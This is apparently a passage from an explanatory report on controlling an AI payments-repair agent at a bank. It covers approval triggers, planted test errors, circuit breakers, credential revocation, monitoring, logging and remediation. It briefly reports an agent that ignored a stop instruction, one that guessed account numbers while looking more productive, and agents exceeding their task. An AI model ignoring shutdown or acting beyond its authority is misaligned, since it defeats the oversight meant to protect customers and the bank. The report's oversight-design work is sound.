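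None of this shows how many approvals a clerk can safely handle. In *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) reviews research on content moderation, another job with a huge volume of decisions, and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. Mahlow notes that researchers do not yet understand such factors well enough.

A rough calculation still helps in choosing which proposals need approval. Suppose 1% of the agent's 2,000 proposals are wrong, good triggers send half of the wrong ones to clerks, and clerks miss 30% of the wrong ones they see.

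| What clerks approve | Hours a day | Wrong proposals among them | Wrong proposals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 14 |
| 400 selected by triggers | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 400 selected at random | 20 | 4 | About 3 |

Triggers that send only the doubtful cases for approval catch half as many errors as requiring approval for every case, in a fifth of the time. If the triggers select cases no better than chance, most of that benefit disappears, so the bank should check which errors the triggers missed.

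The bank should also measure the clerks' performance. Crowell & Moring say that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective, and JPMorganChase suggests reviewing them for signs of rubber-stamping. The approval rate alone does little to distinguish careful clerks from careless ones. If 10 of 400 proposals are wrong, a clerk who judges every proposal correctly approves 97.5%, and one who approves everything without checking approves 100%.

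Airports deal with this by inserting false images of weapons into baggage scans. A bank could plant five wrong proposals a day in the approval queue, with code in the release tool to block any that a clerk approves. After 20 days, the bank could estimate the share of planted errors that clerks catch, to within about nine percentage points. Clerks would also see wrong proposals more often, which may help them stay alert.

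### Run-time controls, from the request to the safe state

Clerks will miss some errors, so the bank also needs controls that do not depend on their attention. Suppose the agent asks to release the $4,200 to Norfield Services instead of Norfield Ltd.

The request first reaches the policy service, which runs outside the model. The service compares the payee's full name with the name on the original instruction, finds a difference and refuses the payment. The case then goes to a clerk. Without a rule about names, the service would allow the payment.

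The limits are checked next. The payment is below $10,000 and the day's total is below $2 million, so both limits allow it. A rate limit, which caps the number of releases in a given period, allows it too. A cap of 200 releases an hour leaves room above the usual 150 but prevents a faulty agent from sending a whole day's payments in a few minutes.

A circuit breaker is a program that suspends an activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose the policy service normally refuses 2 of every 100 requests, and the breaker suspends releases if the service has refused more than 10 of the last 100. At the normal refusal rate, chance alone would almost never trip the breaker. If a fault raised refusals to 20%, the breaker would trip after about 55 requests, or 22 minutes. By then the service would have allowed about 44 releases, some of which may also be wrong. This breaker would not react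 to errors that the policy rules do not catch. The bank needs a second, slower breaker for those errors, which counts payments returned by other banks.

A person can also suspend the agent by revoking its credential. This works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop, as the one in Summer Yue's inbox did, because the tools refuse its calls. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the design. If the release tool accepts a token for an hour without checking whether it is still valid, the agent could make another 150 releases after someone revokes the credential. With five-minute tokens, it could make about 12.

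Finally, the agent must end up in a safe state, one where it can remain without causing further harm. JPMorganChase wants firms to consider whether an agent can pause, return to such a state or hand its work to a person, and whether it can avoid repeated retries when something is wrong. For the payments-repair agent, a safe state means that it cannot release anything and that every open case has an owner. Cases in which the agent has only made a proposal go to clerks. If the agent has requested a release that the payment system has not confirmed, staff must find out whether the money left before they try again, because the shutdown could otherwise cause duplicate payments.

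| Control | One wrong $4,200 release | A hundred wrong releases in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check on full names | Stops it | Stops those where the names differ |
| Approval by a clerk | Stops it if a trigger selects it and the clerk notices | Stops some |
| Limit of $10,000 per payment | No effect | No effect if each is smaller |
| Daily and hourly limits | No effect | Cap the loss |
| Circuit breaker | No effect | May stop the later ones |
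| Revoked credential | Too late | Stops the later ones |
| Daily sample of 50 | 3% chance of finding it afterwards | 97% chance of finding at least one afterwards |
| Log | Records it | Records them |

Only the policy check and the clerk can stop an individual wrong payment from being released, so a bank that relies on a circuit breaker and a shutdown switch accepts that some wrong payments will go out before either takes effect.

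The payments manager must also be willing to use the switch. If the bank has kept eight people who can repair payments, they can handle 400 cases a day, and a full day's shutdown would leave 1,600 unrepaired. A manager who knows this may hesitate while wrong payments continue. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC contemplates an inventory that records each use case's fail-over arrangements. That entry could list trained staff in other departments and the payments to prioritise. The bank should rehearse the shutdown on an ordinary working day to check that the borrowed staff still have access to the payment system, which it cannot learn from a written plan.

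### Monitoring an agent that appears healthy

Operations teams usually monitor whether a program is running and how many of its calls fail. Neither measure detects when an agent releases a wrong payment, because the agent is running and its call to the release tool succeeds.

The usual figures can improve as the harm grows. Suppose the agent starts to guess between possible account numbers, as it did when the clerk told it to clear the queue. It would look more productive on a dashboard because it would complete 230 cases an hour instead of 200 and send fewer to clerks. The team should therefore investigate a sudden fall in cases sent to clerks as seriously as a rise in errors.

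Better measures track the results of payments: how many payments other banks return, how many suppliers complain, and how often a supervisor checking a sample of released payments disagrees with the release. JPMorganChase would also look for signs that an agent is going beyond its task, such as accessing more customer records than a case needs.

Some of these signals arrive late. If a fault raises the number of wrong releases from 2 a day to 30, and suppliers take five working days to complain, 150 wrong payments will have gone out before the first complaint. The daily sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong release on the first day, which is a good reason to keep sampling even when nothing seems wrong.

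A second AI model could read every case and flag unusual ones for a person to review. Shaping Tomorrow reports that members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. It also reports that IOSCO notes rising concern about control and accountability for such systems. For the payments-repair agent, a monitoring model could add cases to the supervisor's sample but should not replace the random part, which would also catch errors the model overlooks.

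### What the log must hold

When a wrong payment comes to light, investigators need to reconstruct how it happened. The OCC's framework refers to records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review. For one release by the payments-repair agent, the log should contain:

- the case number, and the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and rules in use
- all the text the model read, with the source of each part, including notes from memory
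- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- the policy service's decision and the rule behind it
- the name of any approver, what the screen showed and how long the approver spent on it
- the payment system's confirmation

Investigators cannot replace these records by running the case again, because the model may answer differently. A complete log shows what the model read and did, but not why it chose one account over another. The agent's explanation may help investigators form a theory, which they should then test by changing one item, such as a note, and running the case many times.

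Logging the agent's sources matters most when one cause affects many payments. Suppose the agent saves a false note about a supplier's account and releases 5,400 payments before someone discovers it 36 working hours later. If the log records the cases in which the agent read the note, staff might have only 12 payments to check. Without that record, they would have to check all 5,400, which would take 270 hours at three minutes each.

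### Undoing what the agent has done

Once the bank has suspended the agent and found the affected payments, it has to put them right. Steptoe advise banks to consider whether they can identify affected customers, reconstruct erroneous actions and correct them. How much the payments team can undo depends on how far each payment has gone:

1. If the payment system has not yet sent the money, staff cancel the payment.
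2. If the money has reached another bank, staff ask that bank to return it. Many payment systems treat a completed transfer as final, so the recipient may have to agree.
3. If the recipient refuses or has spent the money, the bank compensates the customer and decides whether to pursue the recipient.

The right supplier is still waiting to be paid in all three cases. In the Norfield case, the bank would probably send $4,200 of its own money to Norfield Ltd at once and recover the first payment later.

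Staff also have to correct the records that the error left behind. The wrong release is now in the customer's payment history, and the agent's memory may contain a note that the repair succeeded. If staff recover the money but don't correct these records, the agent may make the same payment again next month.

Before the agent restarts, someone should show that the bank has found the cause, or at least that a control in code now blocks the same result. The person who accepted the residual risk should then approve the restart in writing. For the first few days, a cautious bank would let the agent only propose repairs.

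### What US supervisors asked in October 2026

On 13 October 2026, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were questioning large, mid-size and smaller banks about agents. The regulators asked about banks' controls on agents in more detail than they had in the summer's routine examinations, and focused particularly on agents in cybersecurity. The owner of the payments-repair agent could answer these questions with evidence from the agent's operation.

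| Question | Evidence for the payments-repair agent |
|---|---|
| What limits does the bank place on the system? | The rules in the release tool, with test results |
| How does the bank monitor and approve its actions? | The triggers, and the share of planted errors that clerks catch |
| Can the bank track and audit its decisions? | A full reconstruction of a release that the examiner picks |
| What prevents it from exceeding its authority? | The requests that the policy service refused |
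| Do people remain involved in key decisions? | The list of cases that need a clerk |
| How can the bank shut it down? | The date of the last rehearsal, and how long the shutdown took |

The report relies on unnamed sources, who said the supervisors were still only gathering information. The three agencies declined to comment. One source said supervisors were asking euro zone banks to make sure they could switch AI systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and that significant gaps remained at some firms.

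### Do the controls cancel the gain?

A payments manager could reasonably object that the bank bought the agent to save work, and that checking its repairs cancels the saving. This is largely right if clerks must approve every repair. Without the agent, 2,000 repairs take 40 clerks eight hours each, or 320 hours in total. Approving them all at three minutes each takes 100 hours, which still saves about two-thirds of the time. But to be sure of the account, a clerk may have to look it up independently, which is most of the original job. At eight minutes each, approval takes 267 hours and saves 17%.

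The other controls take much less time. Clerks spend 20 hours a day on the cases that triggers select and 16 on the 100 cases that the agent cannot repair, and the supervisor spends two and a half on the sample. The total is about 39 hours a day, 88% less than the original work. Rehearsals, investigations and maintenance of the rules reduce the saving, but probably not by much for an agent of this size.

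The manager can also work out what the extra approvals are worth. Under the earlier assumptions, requiring approval for every payment catches seven more wrong payments a day than requiring it for the selected fifth, and takes 80 more hours. If each wrong payment costs the bank $500, the extra work saves $3,500 a day, or about $44 an hour, which may be close to a clerk's hourly cost. If the rules in code have already reduced the agent's errors to two a day, the same 80 hours save only about $350.

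For large payments, however, even an hour of two people's time would be worth spending on a check, because a single wrong transfer of $2 million could cost as much as 4,000 average errors.
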